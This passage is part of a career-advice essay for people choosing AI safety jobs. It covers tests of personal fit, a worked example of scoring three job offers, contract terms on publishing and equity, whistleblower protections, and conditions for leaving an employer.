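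| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The conversion in the last column again assumes bell curves. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same planned questions, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. A work sample is a task taken from the job.

The selection methods that best predict performance are specific to the job. Work samples are also fairly consistent. Their estimated correlation with performance is above 0.21 in about 90% of settings, compared with 0.18 for structured interviews, although interviews predict better on average. Interest in the work predicts performance to some extent, but less well than a work sample. An offer or rejection after a friendly half-hour chat is only weak evidence of how well someone would do the job.

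Combining methods improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 with job performance across all combinations of up to five common methods. These studies are about employers choosing among applicants, but an applicant who tries samples of the work in two jobs is making much the same comparison, and can keep adding evidence until the answer is clear enough.

### Four tests, from cheap to expensive

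It makes sense to start with quick tests and go on to longer ones only if the results are encouraging. The candidate should write down beforehand what result would change the plan, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The times below are rough guesses.

| Test | Time | What it mainly tests | Change the plan if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a small piece of the work | 10 to 40 hours | Motivation, some ability | The candidate keeps putting off the main task, or is no faster at the second attempt |
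| Talk to someone in the role | 1 hour | Whether that piece was typical | The tasks that fill most of this person's week are the ones the candidate disliked |
| Do a short project | 4 to 8 weeks, part-time | Performance | Two people who know the subject wouldn't use the result or advise a second project |
| Do a work trial or fellowship | Days to months | Pace, agreement with the organisation | The supervisor wouldn't hire the candidate for similar work, or the candidate couldn't keep up the pace for two years |

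For technical research, Ngo recommends reproducing a published paper, which involves writing the code, debugging it and interpreting the results. The candidate can then try to improve on the paper's method. Ngo says people from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need, since first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start and coding skill matters more. He wrote that in 2023, before AI tools did so much of the coding, so a candidate should now focus on the work they can't hand over to those tools, such as deciding which experiments to run and noticing when a result is wrong.

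For governance research, Ngo suggests picking one narrow topic and writing about it. He thinks a newcomer could plausibly add to what the field knows within six months. A quicker first test would be to write a two-page proposal for how inspectors could detect an undeclared data centre. Someone considering operations could plan and run a one-day workshop on a fixed budget.

The conversation comes second, even though it takes less time, because people ask better questions once they have tried the work. The most useful request is to go through the other person's calendar from last week hour by hour, because people asked to describe their job tend to mention the interesting parts.

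Most research fails, so the reviewers of a short project should look at how the candidate made decisions and how quickly they improved, as well as whether the idea worked. Suppose a candidate thinks they have a 30% chance of being very good at this work. People who would be very good get a favourable review 80% of the time, and others 30% of the time. A favourable review raises the candidate's chance to 53%, and an unfavourable one cuts it to 11%. Two favourable reviews, the second from someone who hasn't seen the first, raise it to 75%. If the two reviews disagree, the chance is about 25%, slightly below the original 30%.

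After a bad result, people should usually try a different role before leaving the field. For example, someone who hates fixing code but writes clear reports could try policy or communications. Most fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies, so many people will have to decide after the short project. They can ask for a work trial once an employer shows interest.

### One researcher's year and a half

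The researcher mentioned earlier who spent about a year and a half testing fit mostly used the time-consuming kind of test. The researcher was a doctoral candidate in AI safety and then a MATS fellow, briefly led an independent research group, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and later joined the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. These roles confirmed that technical research was the right kind of work and revealed several preferences that a weekend project could hardly have shown.

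One of the researcher's preferences was for a senior position at a less prestigious organisation over a junior one somewhere well known. They need the freedom to choose their work because they find it almost impossible to make themselves do work that doesn't interest them, and several people had told them that they had strong research judgement. They admit that nobody stops a person with so much freedom from wasting a lot of time. A beginner whose judgement is untested should probably choose a junior post with a manager who has time to teach.

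The researcher learned from two training programmes that they burn out easily and need a sustainable pace. Some weeks they can happily work more than 60 hours, and other weeks they don't want to touch their work. Many people would find such an uneven rhythm stressful. Anyone might need several months in a demanding job to learn what pace suits them, which is a good reason to ask about hours and deadlines before accepting a permanent job.

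Other preferences also vary from person to person. The researcher has far more ideas than one person could carry out, likes to start projects and hand them over, and is not especially good at managing them. Someone like this suits a small team with a strong organiser and would be poorly suited to working alone. The researcher also cares little about pay, which is harder for someone with children or debts.

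The researcher's reasons for staying outside the AI companies would apply to many other people. The researcher thinks society needs reliable public knowledge about AI to take part in decisions about it, and that companies restrict what their staff can publish. Those restrictions affect all staff, although they matter less to someone who protects models from theft. Some outside employers also keep their findings private, as government testers often do. The researcher also fears that a company's incentives would distort their thinking. Everyone at a company faces those incentives, but some people resist them better than others, and only how well a candidate would resist them is a question of personal fit. The restrictions belong under mission, and a candidate who also counts them under personal fit gives them twice the weight they deserve.

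The researcher now looks for jobs as an early employee of an independent research organisation with ambitious aims, a complementary team and reasonable hours. Few jobs offer all of that, so it helps anyone with a similar list to decide, ideally before an employer asks them to compromise, which item they would give up first.

### Career stage and AI timelines

Time spent testing is worth more to someone with many useful years of work ahead. That depends on their age and on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most kinds of work. Suppose someone has T useful years left and spends t of them on tests that produce nothing else of value. The tests are worth it if they raise the person's output in each remaining year by more than

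t / (T − t)

A year and a half of testing requires an improvement of about 5% if the person has 30 years left, 18% with 10 years, 43% with 5 years and 100% with 3. Someone who thinks 5 years and 30 years are equally likely can use the average of 17.5 years, which gives about 9%. They should require more if they think work done shortly before very powerful AI arrives matters most.

Short tests are worth doing on almost any timeline. A 40-hour test takes about a fiftieth of a working year, so even with three years left, improving your output by less than 1% would make up for the time. Short timelines mainly count against long preparation that produces nothing useful along the way. Ngo advises students to make sure their supervisor would be excited to oversee some research relevant to alignment, because doctorates are long and timelines may be short. For policy, he mentions short master's degrees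 and fellowships as quick routes towards mid-career jobs. The researcher's year and a half probably took less time away from useful work than the formula suggests, because much of it was real research.

People in the middle of their careers have already done many of these tests in their work. A security engineer who has spent eight years investigating break-ins knows whether she can handle the pace, and can go straight to a short project on AI systems. But she should judge her fit by what she achieved in those years rather than by how long she worked, since years of experience predict performance hardly better than chance.

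### Resisting pressure at a frontier company

80,000 Hours lists qualities that suit people to working at a frontier AI company. One is an excellent understanding of AI risk, which would help at any employer in the field. Strict security habits matter because the companies handle sensitive information, and social skills matter if the job's value comes from persuading colleagues. The other qualities, which help an employee resist the company when necessary, include withstanding social pressure, questioning whether the work does good, and being financially and psychologically ready to leave.

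Some disagreement with colleagues can be part of a good fit, provided that the person can live with it and still do excellent work. A meta-analysis by Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that people who fitted their organisation well were less likely to want to quit. At most employers that is good for everyone, but at a company whose work may be dangerous, an employee who feels completely at home may be slow to notice when it is time to leave.

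Candidates can judge how easily they are led by recalling the last time they disagreed with a group whose approval or money they needed, what they did about it and how it affected them. This is better than relying on their own opinion, because few people think of themselves as easily led. They can then ask a friend who was there what happened. Someone who has worked for several years and can't think of an example should assume that they are about as easy to influence as anyone else. Someone who has a new example every week may be objecting too often. 80,000 Hours advises employees to pick their battles, and colleagues soon stop listening to a person who objects to everything.

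## Comparing offers: a worked example

A candidate who has judged each offer on mission, team, centrality, influence and fit still has to turn those judgements into one choice. Scoring the offers helps, mainly because it shows which judgements the choice depends on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Exclude any job that would do more harm than good, and any that breaks a fixed limit on pay, location or family life.
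2. Rate each remaining offer from 1 to 10 on every criterion, in writing, before discussing it with anyone.
3. Combine the ratings, once by adding them and once by multiplying them.
4. Change the doubtful ratings one at a time and see whether the order changes.
5. Find the cheapest fact that could change which offer comes first, and go and get it.

Harmful jobs have to be ruled out before scoring because a scale from 1 to 10 can't represent harm. A job rated 1 for mission and 9 for everything else has a sum of 37, more than any of the three offers below. Multiplying the ratings penalizes the 1 more heavily, but if the candidate rated the mission 2, the job's product would still be the second highest of the four.

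The candidate should decide what the scores mean before using them. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British civil servants, warns against "simple scoring", in which people lose sight of what a criterion means. Someone choosing a job needs less rigour than a government, but can write down what the scores mean in half an hour.

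| Criterion | A rating of 3 | A rating of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Nobody can explain how the work would reduce risk | Each step is plausible, and the organisation has made sacrifices for its aims |
| Team | The manager has no time for new staff | The manager gives specific comments within days |
| Centrality | Hardly anyone the staff talk to could use the results | Several organisations already use the results |
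| Influence | The last person in the job can't name a decision they changed | The last person changed several important decisions a year |
| Fit | The candidate disliked most of the ordinary tasks | Two people who know the subject would use the candidate's work |

The guide also recommends ranking the options on a criterion before giving them numbers, because people repeat their rankings more consistently than their ratings.

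### Three invented offers

In this invented example, Leila, a researcher with seven years' experience, has three job offers. She has already concluded that the job at the frontier company would reduce risk on balance.

| Offer | Mission | Team | Centrality | Influence | Fit | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety researcher at a frontier company | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 34 | 11,340 |
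| B. Research director at a small evaluator | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 34 | 13,440 |
| C. Technical adviser at a government institute | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 32 | 10,080 |

Her influence ratings take into account what the next-best candidate would do in each job. Her 7 for fit at B is largely a guess, because she has never directed other people's research.

If one offer is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, you can rule out the weaker one. B matches or beats C on four of the five criteria, so C stays in consideration only because it is better connected.

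A and B have the same total. A is 3 points ahead on team and 4 on centrality, while B is 3 ahead on mission and 4 on influence, so Leila has to decide which pair she would rather have. She gave both offers a 7 for fit, so the weight she puts on fit doesn't affect the choice between them.

B ranks first by product because its ratings are more even. When two offers have the same sum, multiplying favours the one without very low ratings. Raising A's influence from 4 to 5 would increase its product by 25%, while raising its team from 9 to 10 would add only 11%.

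If Leila doubles the weight on team, the sums become 43 for A, 40 for B and 38 for C, so A wins. Doubling centrality also favours A, doubling mission or influence favours B, and doubling fit leaves the two tied. Because the result depends on the weights, she needs a reason for the ones she chooses. A beginner has a good reason to double team, because beginners gain most from a good manager. But Leila is presumably not a beginner, since one employer wants her as its research director, so equal weights are a sensible start.

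If B's fit is 5 instead of 7, its product falls to 9,600, which puts it last, and its sum falls to 32, level with C. Unlike the weights, B's fit is something Leila can find out.

### When to add and when to multiply

Adding ratings makes sense if a point on one criterion is worth the same whatever the other ratings are. According to the Government Analysis Function, a common sign that this condition fails is that someone answers "it depends" when asked how much a criterion matters. Leila would say this about influence, because power to change decisions is worth little in an organisation whose work achieves nothing. She would also say it about fit, which multiplies the value of a role. Adding makes more sense for team and centrality, because the skills she learns and the people she meets would be useful later even if this job achieved nothing.

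She can therefore calculate two figures for each offer. Mission × influence × fit is a rough guide to what she might achieve in the job, and comes to 140 for A, 448 for B and 240 for C. Team + centrality is a rough guide to what she might gain from the job, and comes to 18, 11 and 13. B looks much better for immediate work and A for learning and contacts. No formula can settle how much of one to give up for the other, so she has to judge that herself.

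The United Nations faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the index used to take the ordinary average of the three, which treated them as perfect substitutes. It now uses the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Critics complained that the change made Africa look much worse than it should. The defence in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* was that people should judge the method on its principles, whether or not they like its results. If Leila's sums and products rank the offers differently, she should likewise ask which assumption fits her case, regardless of which offer she hoped would win.

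Both methods also have technical weaknesses. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or Multiply?*, warns that rescaling the ratings can change a ranking based on sums. For example, if Leila divided every rating by the best one on that criterion, the sums would become 4.13 for A, 4.22 for B and 3.91 for C, breaking the tie in B's favour although she had learned nothing new. Multiplying avoids this problem, and Tofallis adds that it can allow for each extra point being worth less than the one before.

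The ranking by product depends on where the scale starts. If Leila decided that a rating of 3 was worth nothing and subtracted 3 from every rating, the products would be 288, 600 and 360, and C would rank above A. The sums would all fall by 15 and keep their order. Multiplying therefore makes sense only if an 8 for influence means roughly twice as much as a 4. Leila's ratings are too rough for her to be sure of that, so she shouldn't give much weight to the gap between A and C.

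### What Dawes found about equal weights

Psychologists have tested whether people do better by adding up a few ratings than by relying on their overall judgement. The best-known summary, Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compares people's predictions in five studies with those of a formula that put each piece of information on a common scale and gave it equal weight. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome or the true value.

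| What people predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
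| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. The best possible weights did even better in four studies, but researchers can find those only after they know the outcomes. When researchers worked out weights from some cases and tried them on others, equal weights beat them in three of the four studies for which Dawes gives figures. Even random weights matched or beat the average judge, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction.

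Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the separate features they had recorded did. Leila may likewise be better at rating five factors separately than at sensing which job is best.

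In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) calls such formulas a "surprisingly strong baseline", though not always the best method. He cites an estimate that an investor with 50 assets would need five centuries of data before supposedly optimal weights reliably beat equal shares. Leila has no data on how similar choices turned out. Effective Thesis' *Weighted Factor Models (WFM) for Careers* gives sample weights of 40% for impact, 30% for fit, 20% for salary and 10% for network. Such weights can record what someone cares about, but nobody has tested whether they lead to better choices.

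Dawes's results only partly support Leila's scoring, because she has no measured outcome to check her ratings against. The researchers in his studies could compare each prediction with a grade or a diagnosis, but nobody will measure how much Leila reduced the risk from AI at B, or how much she would have reduced it at A. If she has misjudged A's mission, adding up the ratings won't correct the mistake. Dawes does discuss cases like this, such as choosing students for a kind of long-term success that nobody can define, and he would still add up the relevant indicators rather than trust intuition. That seems reasonable, but none of his five studies tests it.

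Weights probably also matter more for Leila than they did in those studies. Dawes explains that different sets of weights usually give similar results as long as high ratings on one criterion don't tend to come with low ratings on another. In Leila's case they do, since the offer with the best team has the worst mission rating, and the most central employer offers the least influence. This is why doubling a single weight turned a tie into a three-point lead. Shortlists often involve such trade-offs, because candidates drop jobs that are bad at everything and quickly accept one that is good at everything.

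### Counting one reason three times

A famous organisation can score well on team, centrality and influence on fame alone. To check for this, Leila can justify each rating in one sentence. If she wrote "the best people work there" for A's team and "everyone wants to work there" for its centrality, she has probably counted its reputation twice. Suppose she then speaks to her future manager and lowers the team rating to 7. A's sum falls to 32 and its product to 8,820, the lowest of the three.

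Dawes describes a case with a similar overlap. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The researchers gave all three equal weight, but the last two were almost perfectly correlated, so harm in effect counted twice as much as stopping power. This seems to have made little difference, because the bullet the city adopted was better than the old one on all three, but the double weight could have decided a closer choice.

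Two criteria can be correlated without double counting. A company can have both an excellent team and excellent connections, for example. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's guidance on public spending, advises analysts to keep correlated criteria unless one clearly causes the other. Leila can check her ratings for double counting by asking how she would rate the same team at an employer she had never heard of.

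### Ratings that follow a favourite

People also change their ratings to suit the offer they already prefer, usually without noticing. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to rate features of a job, such as its salary, holidays, office and commute. The students then chose between two imaginary offers, one in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most chose the lively location. When they rated the other features again, they tended to rate the chosen job's features higher and the rejected job's lower. They also changed their ratings of how important most of the features were, although the location had no bearing on those features.

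In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues removed the difference in location and told another 80 students to put off their decision. Some ratings shifted before the students committed, though the early shift was clear only among those who preferred one of the two employers. The shifts were smaller than in their earlier work on legal cases. The researchers suggest this is partly because legal arguments are more ambiguous than salaries and commutes. Mission and influence are ambiguous too, so Leila's ratings may shift more easily than the students' did.

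A close choice makes this worse. In the snack-choice experiments in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, people's ratings shifted more when the two snacks had started out close in overall value. Leila's offers are tied at 34. She may not notice any drift. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students through a year of job hunting and found that they overestimated how consistent their preferences had been.

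Leila should therefore date her ratings and send them to a friend before she discusses the offers with anyone. After that, she should change a rating only if she can write down the new fact that justifies it. She should also settle the weights before those discussions, since they are just as easy to adjust. *Always think never apply*, a satirical post, recommends changing the weights until every option scores the same, so that the reader can keep thinking forever.

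### How big a lead has to be

The product 13,440 comes from five guesses, so it is less exact than it looks. Taking the fifth root puts the products back on the original scale, where A scores 6.5, B 6.7 and C 6.3.

The sums are no more precise. Suppose each rating is typically wrong by about a point, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The difference between two sums then has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 points. C is only 2 points behind B, so it still has about a 26% chance of being the better offer. Leila would need a lead of about 4 points to be 90% sure of the order, and more if her errors are larger.

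Even a comfortable lead may depend on the weights. In an example in the Treasury supplement, one option leads another 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering the weights on two others, leaves the first option behind, 82.5 to 83.

### Finding the cheapest useful fact

80,000 Hours' *How to make career decisions* suggests asking what information could most change the ranking, and which of it would be easiest to get. Leila can give each doubtful rating a plausible range and calculate which offer has the highest product at each end, holding the other ratings fixed. The ranges and times here are invented.

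| Doubtful rating | Plausible range | First at the low end | First at the high end | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mission | 3 to 7 | B | A | Weeks of reading, perhaps without an answer |
| A's influence | 3 to 6 | B | A | An hour with the last person in the job |
| B's team | 5 to 8 | A | B | A five-day work trial |
| B's fit | 5 to 9 | A | B | The same work trial |
| C's fit | 4 to 7 | B | C | A weekend writing a sample briefing |

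The conversation about A comes first because it takes only an hour and could change the result. If A's influence score is 6, its product rises to 17,010, and B would need a fit score of 9 to beat it. If A's influence score stays at 4, the work trial at B becomes the most useful next step.

The trial would help Leila more than further thought about the weights because it tests her fit and shows how the team works, and what she learns about either could move B out of first place. She could spend a week deciding whether team deserves a weight of 1.2 or 1.5 without learning anything more about the jobs. Any increase in that weight also breaks the tie in A's favour, so by raising it she would mostly be choosing the winner.

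To estimate the trial's value roughly, suppose B's fit is equally likely to be 5, 7 or 9. Without a trial, she chooses B, whose average product is 13,440. If she learned B's exact fit from a trial, she would choose A when it was 5 and B otherwise, for an average of (11,340 + 13,440 + 17,280) / 3 = 14,020. The gain is about 4%, while the five-day trial takes about 1% of the working time in a two-year job. A real trial is less accurate, so the gain from learning about fit would be smaller, though she would also learn about the team.

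Leila may never be sure how to rate A's mission, so she can leave the rating at 5 and remember that a different rating could also change the ranking.

People often overlook simple tests. 80,000 Hours describes an academic who had thought for some time about where to spend a year's sabbatical but had not considered visiting the top choice for a week. *How to make career decisions and have impact* recommends tests whose result could go either way. If Leila is certain that the trial will go well, or would take the job even if it went badly, she can skip it.

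She should stop researching when her time runs out or new facts no longer change her ranking, and then wait a few days before deciding. If she still feels uneasy about the top offer, 80,000 Hours advises her to work out why. It thinks instinct is poor at predicting which career will do the most good but fairly good at judging whether a boss is trustworthy. If her unease is about the manager, she probably rated the team too highly.

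### Pay, location and family

Some practical needs are fixed limits, and Leila should apply them before scoring anything. If she needs £55,000 a year to pay for her rent and childcare, she should rule out a job that pays £45,000. If she just gave it a low score for pay, a high score for mission could offset that, and she still couldn't pay the rent. The same goes for a partner who can't move or a parent who needs her nearby.

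Other needs are matters of degree and can form a sixth criterion. 80,000 Hours includes pay, commute and other life goals in its list of factors, and tells people to write down even their least noble motives, because they won't be able to ignore them for long. Its *Framework worksheet* has space for users to add their own factors. Leila might call hers "daily life". A would mean moving her family to another city, B would mean late nights before big model releases, and C is a short cycle ride from home with regular hours. If she rates them 4, 6 and 9, the sums become 38, 40 and 41, and C moves from last to first. C also comes first if she multiplies the ratings.

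Here too, if she lowered B's fit because of the late nights, she should count them only once. Extra pay also matters less as salary rises. An extra £20,000 might change a family's life at £55,000 but hardly affect it at £175,000, so a rating for pay should level off. The Government Analysis Function prefers to keep money out of the scores and compare it with the total afterwards. Leila could do the same by asking whether A's higher salary is worth giving up what she would achieve at B.

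Before Leila rejects an offer over a practical problem, she should find out whether the employer can solve it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who doesn't want to move and negotiates to work mostly from home. If A agreed to that, she might raise its rating for daily life from 4 to 7, which would bring its sum to 41, the same as C's.

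## Terms to settle before joining, and when to leave

Leila based her ratings on what her interviewers told her about each job. Whichever employer she joins can later give her a new manager or move her to another project. Before signing, she should get written confirmation of the terms her ratings depend on and decide what would make her leave.

### Six terms to ask about

A promise is strongest as a clause in the contract or in a letter that both sides sign. An email from the future manager is weaker, because many contracts cancel earlier promises, but it gives both sides the same record to check a year later. A remark in an interview is hard to rely on once the interviewer has left the organization.

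| Term | What to ask for | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and reporting line | The main projects for the first year, the share of time they will take, and the manager's name | Job description attached to the offer letter |
| Reassignment | Notice before any move, the right to refuse capabilities work, and a few months' pay if refusing ends the job | Contract clause for a senior hire, email for a junior one |
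| Publishing and speaking | Which writing needs approval, who gives it and how many days they have | Signed letter |
| Non-disparagement | No ban on criticising the employer, now or as a condition of keeping pay or shares | Contract clause, plus a copy of the standard exit papers |
| Equity | When shares vest, when the holder can sell them, and whether the company can cancel them or buy them back | The full equity plan, not a summary |
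| After leaving | Any limits on joining a rival, recruiting former colleagues or advising a government | Contract clause, checked by a local employment lawyer |

Few candidates will get all of this. A junior candidate can at least insist on seeing the documents, which costs the employer almost nothing.

A promise of "safety work" gives little protection against reassignment, because the employer decides what counts as safety. A specific promise, such as "at least 80% of your time on testing models for deception, for twelve months", is much harder to reinterpret. An employer may reasonably refuse to fix a researcher's projects for a year. In that case, the candidate should ask for notice of any reassignment and a chance to object. 80,000 Hours advises employees to watch for changes that stop a role from having the effect they wanted, and to act on them.

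### Approval for writing and outside contacts

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith spent a fair amount of time settling what he could publish as an employee. Only writing about his work there needs the company's approval, though he also keeps its communications staff informally updated on what else he plans to write about AI. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

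This agreement divides writing by subject, which is easier to apply than a rule against harming the company. It is still unclear in some cases, since an essay on how any company should instruct its models would be about both AI in general and his own job. A candidate can test a draft agreement by describing three articles they might write and asking which would need approval.

Conversations with outside researchers need the same treatment. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers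 dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, a new employee shouldn't rely on working norms. An email naming the outside groups they may talk to and the kinds of information they may share would help if those norms changed.

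### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The agreement lasted for life, and staff would break it even by admitting that it existed, according to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

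About a week after Vox published the story, OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff, except where the promise bound both sides, as Quartz reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a majority of past employees, so some may still be bound. OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled vested shares and never would, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. According to Gizmodo, Sam Altman and other executives had reportedly signed the documents that contained the provisions for taking shares back. A candidate who reads only the offer letter could miss provisions like these.

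OpenAI now publishes its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which had sent OpenAI criticisms of the previous version, describes the new one in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. This is a real improvement on 2024, but a company can rewrite a policy more easily than a signed contract.

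### Which whistleblower protections are in force

The main law written for this situation in the United States is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (METR, 2026). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law works together with the state's general employment law and protects two groups differently.

Any employee with a contract under California law can report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. A large developer breaks SB 53 if, for example, it publishes materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. Staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a danger when no law has been broken. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it must come from one of a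 few causes, such as a model escaping control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Nobody knows exactly which employees are in this second group, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

These provisions protect reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They don't cover reports to journalists, so they would not protect a public warning like Jacob Coxon's. They also exclude contractors and outside evaluators, who do much of the testing. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for one with over $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, partly because the company must prove that it did not retaliate.

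Proof matters because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

From 2 August 2026, European Union protection against retaliation was due to cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus* by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025.

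The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was pending in early November 2026, after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to get it passed quickly in September, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover contractors and stop employers from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who make protected reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but note that it excludes staff of independent evaluators, doesn't protect visas, and doesn't specify whether a wronged employee could recover unvested shares.

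Candidates should check the law again before relying on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate package in the House of Representatives would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, and that one of its authors hoped for a vote in December.

Reporting a danger may also achieve little. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites an AIWI survey of frontier company staff in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The result may be skewed, since AIWI campaigns for stronger protections and people with worries may have been more likely to answer. Still, an employee considering a report should first pay for an hour with an employment lawyer.

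### How shares make it harder to leave

Suppose Leila takes offer A, at the frontier company, and gets $800,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $600,000. She may still have a reason to stay after all these shares have vested. If the company gives her another $400,000 in shares at the end of each year, on the same terms, she will have $1 million unvested after four years. A rising share price would increase the amount. She can weaken the incentive to stay by asking for more salary and fewer shares, or for monthly vesting, so that no single date is worth waiting for.

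Shares can also limit where Leila works next. If she joins an evaluator while holding $600,000 of her old employer's shares, and her report lowers their price by 5%, she loses $30,000. She may be honest, but readers of a mild report can't tell whether the evidence was mild or she was protecting her money. A government institute would face a similar problem, because a rival company could complain that someone advising its regulator profits from a competitor. Before accepting shares, Leila should ask the two or three places she might work next whether she would have to sell them, and ask the frontier company whether it would let her.

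Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic's equity but said he might give it up later. He agrees that it creates a conflict of interest, but he values what the money could do for charity, his family and his freedom to choose later work. An Anthropic employee who replied to his essay thought that colleagues and status bias people far more than shares do. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. A third suggested that an employee with shares may argue for caution more persuasively, because colleagues can see that caution would cost that employee money.

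Pledging the shares to charity removes most of the personal gain, but some conflict remains because the donor still wants the charity to get more. Selling the shares removes the conflict completely. Leila should at least avoid helping decide whether a model is safe to release while most of her wealth depends on that decision.

### Setting the conditions for leaving

Jobs usually get worse gradually, and each change looks too small to resign over. Before her first day, Leila can write down three events that would make her reconsider the job. Each should be something another person could confirm, because a condition like "if I lose confidence in the leadership" is too easy to reinterpret.

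| Employer | Events that would trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | It releases a model before finishing the tests its own policy requires. Over half of her time in a quarter goes to work that product teams asked for. Nobody approves or rejects her paper within 60 days. |
| Nonprofit | It has less than six months' money left and no signed grant. The director softens a finding at a funder's request. No outside organisation uses any of the team's work for a year. |
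| Government institute | A minister removes her subject from the mandate. Two developers refuse access before release and nobody senior objects. Her manager's post stays empty for six months. |

A trigger should lead to a review rather than an automatic resignation, because some will be false alarms. If one job in five goes bad, and triggers go off in 80% of bad jobs and 15% of good ones, then a job where one has gone off has about a 57% chance of being bad. That justifies a weekend of hard thought, and perhaps a job application, but not resigning immediately.

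Triggers miss things, so Leila also needs a fixed review date, such as her first anniversary in the job. She should ask a friend whose income doesn't depend on her employer to check with her that day whether any of the three events has happened. She should be able to answer yes or no for each event without revealing confidential information. The friend should keep the original list, because companies have rewritten their own promises when those became hard to keep, and an employee can do the same.

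None of this works if she can't afford to leave. If her household spends $7,000 a month and finding another job might take eight months, she needs $56,000 in savings that she can withdraw quickly. Her employer's shares shouldn't count toward that amount, because whatever makes her want to leave may also lower their price. She should also keep her spending below what an outside job would pay, since savings can cover a gap between jobs but not a permanent cut in income. Someone whose visa depends on the employer should find out before starting how long they could stay in the country after resigning.

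### Staying to improve things

People who are unhappy with an employer often stay because they hope to change it, but they should become less hopeful if nothing changes. Suppose Leila initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her managers listen. If they do, she has a 40% chance each year of changing something important; otherwise she has none. After one year without a change, the chance that they listen falls to about 38%, and after two, to about 26%. She should judge by what she has changed rather than by how often people have thanked her for raising a concern.

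The other side of the comparison is the value of what she would do next, plus the effect of her leaving. For most people, leaving has almost no effect. Coxon is an exception, since lawmakers from both parties called for new AI rules within days of his resignation, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports, although that summer's break-ins had given them another reason to act.

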